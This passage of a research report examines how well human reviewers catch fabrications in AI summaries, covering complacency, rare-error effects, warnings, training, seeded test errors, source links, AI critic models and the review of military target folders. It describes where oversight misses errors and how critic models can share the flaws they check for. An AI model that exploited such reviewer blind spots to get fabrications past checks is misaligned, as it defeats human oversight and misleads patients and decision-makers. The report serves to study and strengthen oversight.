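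None of these calculations includes omissions. A deadline shorter than the time needed to read the source makes a full search for them impossible.

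## Does a good record make reviewers check less?

A reviewer with plenty of time may still decide not to check. Suppose a doctor has compared 200 AI summaries with the patients' records and found one fabrication. Checking the next summary will feel like wasted effort, and it will usually turn up no fabrication. This reduced checking of a system that has usually been right is called automation complacency.

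Even doctors who open every record are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare (the prevalence effect introduced earlier). A doctor who expects to find nothing may stop reading at the first passage that roughly matches the summary, or may notice a discrepancy but assume they misread something.

Complacency and the prevalence effect need different remedies. Software can log whether a reviewer opened the source, so a hospital could detect complacency and insist on a check. The log would not reveal the prevalence effect, because a reviewer can open the source, read it quickly and miss the error.

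A system with a good record makes few errors, so reviewers' trust in the system and the rarity of its errors increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate in experiments. Researchers can isolate the effect of trust by giving two groups the same errors but different histories with the system, and the effect of rarity by having people search for targets without an automated system.

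### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the experiment described earlier, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues first gave their supposed AI system a good record. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
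| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions clearly misled radiologists at every level of experience. But the experiment can't show how much the ten opening correct suggestions contributed, because every radiologist saw them. It compares each radiologist's ratings when the suggestions were correct with their ratings when the suggestions were wrong. The results could have been the same without those ten if the radiologists trusted the system because of how the researchers had presented it, or if they would defer to any second opinion.

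Researchers could measure the effect of the opening run by putting several wrong suggestions into it for half of the radiologists, telling everyone the correct categories, and then giving both groups the same 40 mammograms. The feedback would matter because people who never learn the right answers can judge a system only by how often it agrees with them.

The prevalence effect probably contributed little, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this is far more than in systems doctors actually use. With so many errors, the good record didn't last, and by the end only 38 of the 50 suggestions (76%) had been correct. If the radiologists noticed this, their trust should have fallen. Comparing their responses to the earliest and latest wrong suggestions would show whether it did.

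An eye-tracking study in the same review comes closer to measuring how much reviewers check. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers were also less likely to look at these cancers, and looked for less time. Complacency would produce this pattern, but the study was small, contained unusually many AI errors and did not vary the AI's track record.

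### Experiments that vary reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) directly varied the reliability of an automated system. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They handled tracking and fuel management themselves while the system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

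Parasuraman and his co-workers found that, after about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. They took this as evidence of complacency. But the constant-reliability group included people whose automation was constantly poor, so the result suggests that people check less when a machine behaves predictably, which isn't quite the same as checking less because it has a good record.

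Complacency also depended on what else the participants had to do. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. A reviewer whose only job is checking summaries may therefore stay more alert than a doctor who checks them between patients.

Checking less can also be a sensible choice for the reviewer. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a person who can accept a machine's answer or make the effort to work out the right one. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, the effort of checking subtracts 0.2, and checking always reveals the right answer. The reviewer should then check only if the machine has more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

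A reviewer whose machine is right 75% of the time checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the machine is right 85% of the time, the reviewer checks nothing and gets 15% of cases wrong, so the better machine leads to worse decisions. The reviewer is still better off, losing an average of 0.15 per case to mistakes instead of 0.2 to checking. The organisation may be worse off if a mistake harms it much more than it harms the reviewer.

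Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications for a software engineering post. They had to decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone, and the researcher knew each applicant's score on an international test. Some recruiters had no AI. Others received AI recommendations that were perfect, about 85% accurate or about 75% accurate, and they knew roughly how accurate their system was. Only 32 applications counted towards the results, after four without AI and eight for practice with it. Recruiters could earn an accuracy bonus of up to $20 on top of an average hourly rate of about $40.

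Recruiters with the 75% system followed its recommendations less often than those with the 85% system and spent longer on each application. They also opened more sections of the applications, though the evidence for this was weaker. These measurements show that people put in less effort when they believe a system is more accurate. Effort measures checking directly, so this is better evidence of complacency than a change in accuracy alone.

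The effect on decisions was much smaller. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published regression that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 74.4% with the 85% system and 75.4% with the 75% system. The gap of one percentage point between the two systems is about a third of a decision in 32 applications and was not statistically significant. The difference was significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

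Collins also notes that the recruiters with the 85% system would have done better by accepting every recommendation. If his figures are right, they must have rejected at least one in eight of its correct recommendations to end up at 74.4%, and more if they also caught some of its mistakes. They may have put in less effort, but their larger problem was that they couldn't tell which recommendations to reject.

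In the model, checking always gives the right answer. That is a poor assumption for judging someone's mathematical ability from a CV, but a better one for document review, because the source usually shows whether a statement is supported. A similar drop in effort may therefore matter more in document review than it did in the experiment, where effort gained the recruiters little.

The two descriptions in the experiment differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. The description of the 85% system called its record very good and mentioned "a few" mistakes, while the other called the record good and mentioned "some" mistakes. Collins suspects that recruiters reacted to these words more than to the numbers. If so, an organisation could affect how carefully its staff check a system just by describing it differently.

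These experiments lasted a few hours at most, but reviewers may use the same system for years. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so they may have differed. Months of relying on AI prompts may also have weakened the endoscopists' own habit of searching. Complacency in the strict sense can't explain the fall, because they had no AI to trust during these procedures.

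### When errors are rare

Research on the prevalence effect mostly uses visual searches without an AI adviser, so trust in a machine can't explain the misses. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People were much less accurate when tools were rare. The researchers were concerned about tasks such as finding knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms, where most images contain no target.

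Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* uses a much larger data set, with millions of searches from a game whose players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them in 27% of cases, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see or less familiar, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

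Fabrications can be as rare as the rarest items in the game. In the earlier evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2 of 100 clinical summaries contained a hallucination. If each summary made 36 claims, as in the fact-checking study from the discussion of time pressure, and each of those two contained one invented claim, about 0.06% of all claims were fabricated. The rate per summary is 2%, which is above the level at which the players did well. Nobody has established whether the rate per claim or the rate per summary matters to a person reading a summary.

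Reviewers may also miss types of error they rarely see. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of mammography, where about 0.5% of patients have cancer but one sign of it, architectural distortion, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. Similarly, a reviewer who often corrects wrong dates may stay good at finding them but miss an invented reason for a decision, because they have hardly ever seen one.

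When errors are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to need stronger evidence before they object. The second effect is a change in the decision criterion introduced earlier. Searching for longer helps a reviewer who stops too soon, but not one who sees a mismatch and dismisses it.

Some of the misses may also be slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that people get used to answering "nothing there" and respond before they can stop themselves. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes, so Fleck and Mitroff doubt that rarity always causes high miss rates. Letting reviewers undo an approval would help less in document review. Slips are probably less common there because approving a summary is slower than pressing a key in an experiment, and a reviewer who never noticed a fabrication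 would have no reason to go back.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to reading, because a person searching a photograph looks for an object, while a reviewer compares a statement with a record. The Seoul experiment described earlier shows that professionals can catch a rare error, but its doctors had just written up the same case, which made the invented splint easy to recognise. A proper test would show reviewers the same fabrications among either many or few other errors, give them the source, and not tell them how accurate the system was.

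### Wrong AI outputs in the PulmoFoundation trial

A recent pathology trial seems to show that wrong AI advice rarely does harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested PulmoFoundation, an AI model that analyses slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without its predictions, four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. They were right 83.2% of the time without AI and 91.7% with it.

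Pathologists who had been right without AI adopted a wrong AI prediction in only 12 of the 5,264 pairs (0.2%). The figure is low partly because the AI was wrong in only 120 pairs. As a share of those 120, the rate is 10%.

| Result | All pairs | Pairs in which the AI was wrong | Pairs in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist changed from right to wrong and matched the AI | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |
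| Final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong prediction | 93 of 5,264 (1.8%) | 93 of 120 (77.5%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |

The 0.2% is the right figure for estimating how much harm the system does overall, but it is a poor guide to whether a pathologist will catch an error when one occurs. The 77.5% understates the pathologists' resistance, because in 81 of those 93 pairs the pathologist had already been wrong without AI. The AI may have made them less likely to reconsider, but it didn't lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis. The 35% comes closest to measuring how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement.

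Even this figure is uncertain, because each pathologist saw every case, so the 120 wrong predictions came from only 15 cases. Some of the 12 pathologists' diagnoses might also have changed on a second reading without AI, particularly if the original answer was partly a guess.

The pathologists did, however, move to the AI's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they were not simply deferring to it. In 797 pairs, the AI was right and the pathologist had been wrong without it. With the AI, the pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 473 of these (59%). In the mammography experiment, by contrast, most wrong suggestions led to wrong ratings, even among very experienced radiologists.

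Part of the difference may be explained by which cases the AI got wrong. PulmoFoundation tended to fail on cases that pathologists also found difficult. Without AI, the pathologists were right in only 28% of the pairs in which PulmoFoundation was wrong, so there were few correct judgements for it to change. In the mammography experiment, researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, and the radiologists could presumably have rated many of those images correctly on their own. A fabrication in a summary can also appear where the facts are simple, as the splint did in Seoul, and a reviewer who trusts the draft may then give up a correct belief.

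Guo and colleagues did not compare a more reliable version of the AI with a less reliable one, so their trial can't show whether the AI's good record made the pathologists less careful. It does show that a very accurate system can improve decisions overall even if its users often fail to correct its mistakes.

### Fewer errors and less checking

A more accurate system will usually leave fewer errors after review, even if complacency and the prevalence effect are both strong. The number of errors left is the number in the drafts multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. If the number of fabrications in the drafts falls to a tenth and the miss rate doubles, the number left after review falls to a fifth. The table shows this for a hypothetical hospital, assuming that reviewers correct every fabrication they notice and add none.

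| | Older system | More accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fabrications in the drafts | 200 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 40% | 80% |
| Fabrications caught | 120 | 4 |
| Surviving fabrications | 80 | 16 |

The hospital is better off with the more accurate system even though each remaining fabrication is twice as likely to get past the reviewer. Worse checking couldn't cancel out the improvement, because even if the reviewers stopped checking altogether, 20 fabrications would survive, a quarter of the original 80.

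A smaller improvement offers less protection. Going from 75% to 85% accuracy, as in the recruiter experiment, reduces the errors in 100 outputs from 25 to 15. If reviewers missed half of the 25 errors from the weaker system, the better system would leave more errors uncaught if they missed more than 83% of its 15. A modest upgrade could therefore do harm if it greatly increased reviewers' trust.

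The higher miss rate also matters if the hospital uses the system more because it has improved. At 16 surviving fabrications per 1,000 summaries, the total would return to 80 once the hospital produced 5,000 summaries. Even with no increase in volume, total harm would return to its earlier level if the surviving fabrications were, on average, five times as harmful as before.

Managers may also give the reviewer too much credit. With the more accurate system, review removes only four of 20 fabrications, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the software. If a hospital then let the system handle riskier cases because a doctor checks every summary, it would be relying on a check that misses four fabrications in five. The doctors might not realise how much they miss. They used to catch a fabrication in about every eight summaries and now catch one in every 250, but they can't work out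 from either rate how many got through.

The greatest danger is that the system gets worse again, perhaps after a software update or when it starts summarising an unfamiliar type of record. If it went back to 200 fabrications per 1,000 summaries and reviewers still missed 80%, 160 would get through, twice as many as with the older system. Reviewers would catch 40, up from four, so a hospital that counted their corrections could notice the increase and warn them before they approved many more summaries.

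## Do warnings, training and source links help?

A hospital that suspects its reviewers check too little can warn them, train them, pay them for accuracy or give them tools that make checking quicker. Researchers have tested versions of most of these remedies, though rarely on people comparing a summary with its source.

### Warnings

Warnings are meant to make readers suspicious enough to look more closely. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a warning, modelled on ChatGPT's disclaimer, that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". They asked 419 Americans to rate the accuracy of 18 answers each, of which six were genuine, six contained minor hallucinations and six contained major ones. In one set, something white in the genuine answer became pale violet in the minor version and neon green in the major one. About half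 the participants saw the warning next to every answer.

Participants rated 25% of the minor hallucinations as inaccurate without the warning and 32% with it. For major hallucinations, the figures were 48% and 57%. Even with a warning, people failed to recognise about two-thirds of the minor hallucinations and more than two-fifths of the major ones. These failure rates slightly overstate the problem, because Nahar and colleagues counted "unsure" as a failure, and an unsure reviewer might go on to open the source.

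The average rating of the genuine answers hardly changed (3.98 out of 5 without the warning, 4.00 with it), so the warning seems to have helped people tell true answers from false ones rather than just making them more willing to object. This is a little surprising, since the same warning appeared next to every answer, but perhaps it made people read more carefully. The warning had no significant effect on how often people "liked" or shared hallucinated answers, so people who doubt a statement may still pass it on.

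The effect of a warning can also depend on the task. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both tasks. Those warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said they checked less often because of the deadline, which the researchers had included to imitate real work.

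The result for summaries is encouraging, but it shows only that students checked more often, not that they caught more errors. Scientific American reports that the increase was significant but doesn't give its size. If Alimardani is right about verification drift, the effect would also fade as people read more.

Warnings can lower trust in AI without protecting people from a particular false claim. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments in which a total of 1,223 people read a misleading AI-generated article. Discrediting AI as a source beforehand reduced participants' general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A simple disclaimer had no effect. Correcting the misinformation did reduce its influence, presumably because a correction identifies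 the false claim, whereas readers given only a warning have to find it themselves.

Some lawyers have ignored much stronger warnings. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who promised not to cite invented cases again, then cited more in his next sentence. Scientific American also reports that court decisions dealing with AI errors, which had seemed to be growing exponentially, have levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter. Publicity and fines may have made lawyers more careful, but better research tools could also explain the levelling off.

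### Training

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of how physicians respond to wrong advice from ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of teaching on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case they could consult a suggestion from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), conventional resources, or both.

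Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

| | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six suggestions | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

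The averages understate the effect of the errors because half of the second group's cases had sound suggestions. If both groups chose the correct diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with sound suggestions, the second group's average of roughly 76% implies that it did so in only about 62% of cases with flawed ones.

The 62% is not a detection rate, because some physicians never saw the wrong suggestions. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and some of those may have worked out the diagnosis before they looked.

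The trial also can't show how much the training helped, because every participant had received it. These physicians lost 14 points to the errors, but untrained physicians might have lost more or the same number. To measure the training's effect, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to receive it or not, and then give flawed suggestions to half of each group.

Physicians in the trial could still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The law students at Wollongong also submitted fabrications after practising verification in class, but that study, like the trial, had no untrained group. Training may help more with checking summaries, because reviewers can learn a definite procedure: open the source, find the passage and compare the wording. The physicians could not have used this procedure to detect a wrong diagnosis, because their cases had no answer to look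 up.

### Pay and feedback

Even a well-trained reviewer may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether pay and feedback reduce "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

Their participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. It followed hidden instructions to give the correct answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

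In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Neither figure distinguishes participants who considered the explanation carefully and found it convincing from those who simply copied the answer. In the second experiment, people followed wrong answers about as often with a 30-second limit (72.3%) as without one (74.6%), which adds to the mixed evidence on time pressure.

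The third experiment tested pay and feedback on 450 people. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected the chatbot's correct answers, when consulted | 12.4% | 7.8% |
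| Puzzles solved when the chatbot's answer was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot's answer was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved with no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Participants with pay and feedback rejected more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so they got better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Their d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, with rejected wrong answers counted as hits and rejected correct answers as false alarms. The improvement was large, but they still followed 58% of the wrong answers.

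Much of the gain probably came from working harder on the puzzles, because participants who received pay and feedback also did far better on the one puzzle they faced without a chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, their success rate was still 19 percentage points lower than without it.

The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Both are harder to provide at work. A hospital that pays reviewers for each error they report gives them a reason to object to accurate statements too. And it can't tell reviewers which errors they missed unless someone else has found them.

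Feedback could even lead reviewers to check less carefully when a system is reliable. Shaw and Nave's participants soon learned that the chatbot was often wrong, but a reviewer whose system makes one error in 50 summaries would mostly learn that checking had been unnecessary.

### Seeded test errors

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports use threat image projection to give screeners feedback. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who report the object learn that it was a test, and those who let the bag through learn that they missed it.

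Seeding gives the airport a detection rate for each screener during ordinary work. It also makes targets less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect. It is harder to establish whether screeners then find more real weapons, because nobody can count the ones they miss and security agencies seldom publish their detection rates. Airport screening therefore shows that seeding can work as a daily routine, but it is weaker evidence of how much seeding improves the search.

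A hospital could do something similar with summaries. Suppose its AI system fabricates something in two of every 100 summaries, and software plants a fabrication in eight others. Reviewers would then encounter a fabrication in one summary in 10 instead of one in 50. When a reviewer approved a summary, the software would reveal any planted error and remove it.

A reviewer who handles 50 summaries a week would see four planted errors in that time, so the hospital would have 100 results after 25 weeks. If the reviewer caught 60, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, give or take about ten percentage points. With ten reviewers, the hospital could estimate their average detection rate with similar precision in two and a half weeks, but it would learn little about any one of them.

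The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Reviewers will catch a physical examination recorded in the note of a telephone call more often than an invented reason for a metformin increase, so a hospital that planted only errors of the first kind would overestimate how often its reviewers catch fabrications. It could make the test more realistic by copying fabrications that reviewers missed and later audits found. It could also remove important facts from a summary, since reviewers seem to have particular trouble noticing omissions.

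A false penicillin allergy seeded into a summary could remain in a patient's record if the software failed to remove it, whereas a fake gun in an X-ray image disappears when the screener moves to the next bag. An organisation can avoid this risk by seeding copies of old summaries, but reviewers may check more carefully if they can tell that a document is a test.

### Links to the source

Warnings, pay and seeded errors give reviewers reasons to check, and source links make checking faster. A tool with claim-by-claim citation links each statement in the summary to the passage that is supposed to support it. If links cut the time per claim in the earlier 40-claim example from 45 seconds to ten, the full check would take less than seven minutes, and a reviewer with five minutes could check 30 claims instead of six or seven.

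Source links should help most with fabrications, because the reviewer can read the cited passage without searching the whole file and object if it doesn't support the statement. Some objections will be false alarms because the supporting passage is elsewhere in the file, but the reviewer can then ask the author or the software to find it.

Source links can also reassure reviewers who never open them, since even irrelevant references tend to reassure people. Links therefore increase detection only if reviewers use them, and a click log would show whether they do.

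*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* cites an experiment by Norkute and colleagues (2021) in which features such as highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in AI-generated summaries and reduced the time they spent editing. This could be because the features helped the experts check faster or because they led the experts to skip checking. Researchers would have to count the errors left in the edited summaries to find out which.

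In the prototype that the same work describes, a language model extracts the key facts from the testimony transcript and records the page and line numbers for each. The tool then compares the summary with these facts. This could make omissions much easier to find, because the reviewer gets a list of possible omissions instead of having to read the whole transcript to find them. The nine transcripts supplied with the prototype average about 3,760 lines.

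One of the examples shows how a link can mislead. A summary says a life insurance policy was valued at $10 million. The cited testimony contains the figure but doesn't mention life insurance. A hurried reviewer who clicks the link and sees "$10 million" may accept the whole statement, much as people accept Moses in a question about the Ark. The prototype labels the citation both accurate and insufficient, so the reviewer has to notice the second label.

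*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* describes a tool for checking summaries but reports no test of it with users. The tool uses language models to extract the facts and judge the citations, so it can overlook a fact or approve a bad citation.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested something close to source links in a controlled experiment. They had 477 people use an AI assistant that gave them misinformation. Depending on the version, the assistant offered no way to verify the information, displayed a verification cue, let people verify if they wished, or required them to. Using the option to verify made people find the information less credible. A more conversational assistant made them find it more credible and increased trust.

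This supports the view that verification helps when people do it. However, Liao and Sundar measured credibility, and a person can find an answer less credible without identifying what is wrong with it. The assistant was also giving misinformation, so finding it less credible was always the right response. Reviewing a mostly accurate summary is harder because the reviewer has to reject one statement and keep the others.

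### Machine critics

A critic is a language model that looks for faults in a text and describes them to the reviewer. Even a reviewer who has no time to open every link could use it to decide where to start.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people who saw a model's critiques of short summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. Each summary covered one aspect of a story, news report or encyclopaedia article. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique the setting is a video game.

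The researchers also asked people to write deliberately misleading summaries with known flaws. Reviewers who had the critiques found these flaws 50% more often. The increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Since nobody can find more than 100% of the flaws, reviewers without the critiques must have found at most about two-thirds of them, even though the texts were short and finding flaws was their only task.

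The assisted reviewers may also have searched less. Saunders and colleagues report that these reviewers took about as many flaws from the model's critiques as unassisted reviewers found in total. If the total rose by half, the assisted reviewers added only about half as many flaws of their own as people working alone. Some of this drop is harmless, because the critiques may have included flaws the reviewers would have found anyway. But if reviewers begin to treat the critiques as complete, they will miss whatever the critiques leave out.

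Saunders and colleagues found signs that even their large models had relevant knowledge about flaws that their critiques left out. The same model learned to write both the summaries and the critiques, so both could contain the same misunderstanding of a text.

In a newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions, three of which contained deliberate errors. The design was partly the same as in the earlier trial with 44 physicians, but this time everyone received flawed suggestions and the researchers varied the help. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on the average judgement of three language models from other model families.

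These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the suggestions alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the benefit came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The traffic lights, the information about ChatGPT's general accuracy, or both could have caused the improvement.

The trial may also overstate how well the critic models detect errors. Researchers inserted the errors, and the three independent models had a good chance of recognising them because none of the models had produced them. When a language model makes its own error, others trained on similar material may also accept it as correct. The physician would then see a green light next to a wrong suggestion, which could be worse than seeing no light.

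Critics also raise false alarms. Nearly six in ten warnings from the GPT-5 citation checker described earlier appear to have been wrong, and a reviewer who believes a wrong warning will remove an accurate statement. A randomised experiment with 2,159 people by DeVerna and colleagues, reported by PsyPost, found that ChatGPT's fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines.

Long use of an AI critic may weaken a reviewer's own ability to find errors. According to MIT News, MIT Media Lab researchers found that people who relied on AI to verify facts for a month became worse at detecting misinformation without it. A hospital could watch for this by occasionally switching off the critic and having reviewers check summaries with planted errors.

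## What does the approver of a target package see and check?

A commander who approves US strikes works mostly from summaries. Under published doctrine, staff condense intelligence reports into a file on each target and then into a short brief, and they present the commander with a plan that draws on many of these briefs. Language models now process text in the main US targeting system, but public accounts don't establish whether they write any of these summaries.

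### What a target package contains

The nearest equivalent of a target package in US doctrine is the electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages about one potential target. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), staff open a folder once they identify a potential target, and use it to store intelligence, planning and legal information. The command responsible for the region must make sure the folder is built, but it can delegate the work to a subordinate command or ask supporting organisations to do part of it.

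The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out what goes into a folder. The main entries cover:

- what the target is, where it is and what it does for the enemy
- what striking it should achieve
- nearby people and property that a strike could harm
- any source of intelligence that the military would lose by striking it
- suggested weapons, points to aim at and an estimate of collateral damage
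- the reports that support the folder

The entry on what the target does is especially important because US doctrine defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary. NATO's definition is broader and covers any area, structure, object, person or group that a commander might act against to create an effect. The US reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations.

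The standards include a sample folder on a fictitious shipping company that acts as a front for a terrorist group. In one entry, the company carries weapons for the group, but the entry on what a strike would achieve is about communications equipment. An approver could notice the mismatch but would need the source reports to resolve it. Another entry records that nobody submitted collateral damage concerns during vetting, but in the agencies' comments the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images, asked staff to add a recreation area. People wrote the sample years before ChatGPT, and it has the same kinds of fault as an AI summary. It was probably meant only to show the layout, so it isn't evidence of how many errors real folders contain.

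The sample has a single field for sources, with space for a report's serial number, originator and date. Unlike the claim-by-claim citations described earlier, it doesn't link each statement to a report. Someone who doubts a statement has to work out which report it came from and then obtain that report.

### Vetting, validation, legal review and approval

Several groups examine a planned target before a strike, and each tests something different.

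| Step | Who does it | What they consider |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Intelligence agencies such as the CIA and NGA | Whether the folder describes the target's function correctly, and how uncertain that is |
| Validation | A target validation board or similar body | Whether the target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement |
| Collateral damage estimate | Trained and certified staff | How much harm to civilians and property a particular weapon risks |
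| Legal review | The commander's military lawyer | How the law of war, other laws and the rules of engagement apply |
| Final approval | The commander of the joint force, or a delegate | Whether to approve, reject or change the prioritised list of targets |

Vetting, the step that most directly checks whether the intelligence is right, is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend it for targets that staff are particularly likely to misidentify or that may also have a civilian use. Their doctrine warns that vetting every target would strain the agencies and leave less time for risky targets. The agencies' answers don't bind the commander. In the sample folder, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agree with the nomination, NGA agrees with a comment and the National Security Agency abstains.

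Validation and legal reviewers mainly apply rules to the facts in the folder. If the folder describes a clinic as a command post, a board can apply the law of war correctly and still approve the clinic as a target. A careful lawyer may ask what evidence supports the description, but someone would have to go back to the reports to answer.

Target folders are long, so staff summarise them in target briefs. Planners then brief the commander on the recommended targets and the reasons for choosing them, normally using a summary of the plan. The commander can ask for more detail, but the formal decision covers a whole list. Targets whose expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President, who are even further from the original reports.

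Targets that emerge during operations go through a faster process called dynamic targeting. Staff still have to identify and validate them, but may describe them in less detail. If an aircraft that finds a target can also attack it, coordination and approval may be much shorter.

Staff have more time to check planned targets, but the target folders can go out of date, since a building can change hands within hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require staff to recheck target graphics, such as annotated satellite images, at least every five years in ordinary planning, and as quickly as possible before operations in a crisis. These procedures may have changed since the documents came out in 2016 and 2018.

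### One statement from report to approver

Suppose an informant has seen armed men carry radios into a building. The table follows an invented statement about that building through the process.

| Document | Wording | Who can compare it with the original report |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | "Armed men took radios into the building on two evenings in March. The source thinks it is a command post." | The agency that collected it |
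| Analyst's summary | "The building was probably a command post in March." | The analyst |
| Target folder | "The building is a command post." | Staff with access who look up the report |
| Target brief | "Command post, staffed day and night." | Staff who go back through the folder |
| Prioritised list | "Command post" | The commander, by asking staff for the report |

The folder contains a distortion because it drops both "probably" and the date. The brief adds a fabrication, since the informant saw the men on only two evenings.

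A person could make either change, and so could a language model used at any step to translate, summarise or draft. An officer might also ask an AI assistant about the building and get an answer that nobody else has reviewed.

Which document an officer must check to find an error depends on the step at which the error entered. Comparing the brief with the folder would show that "staffed day and night" has no support, but not that "probably" was dropped, because the word is already missing from the folder. If the mistake had entered in the analyst's summary, the summary, folder, brief and list would all agree, and only the original report would show the problem. An officer who checks several of these documents may therefore think that several sources confirm the statement when all of them rest on one informant.

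Vetting lets the intelligence agencies compare the folder with their own reports, including ones the folder doesn't cite. But vetting happens before staff write the target brief, so it can't catch anything the brief adds.

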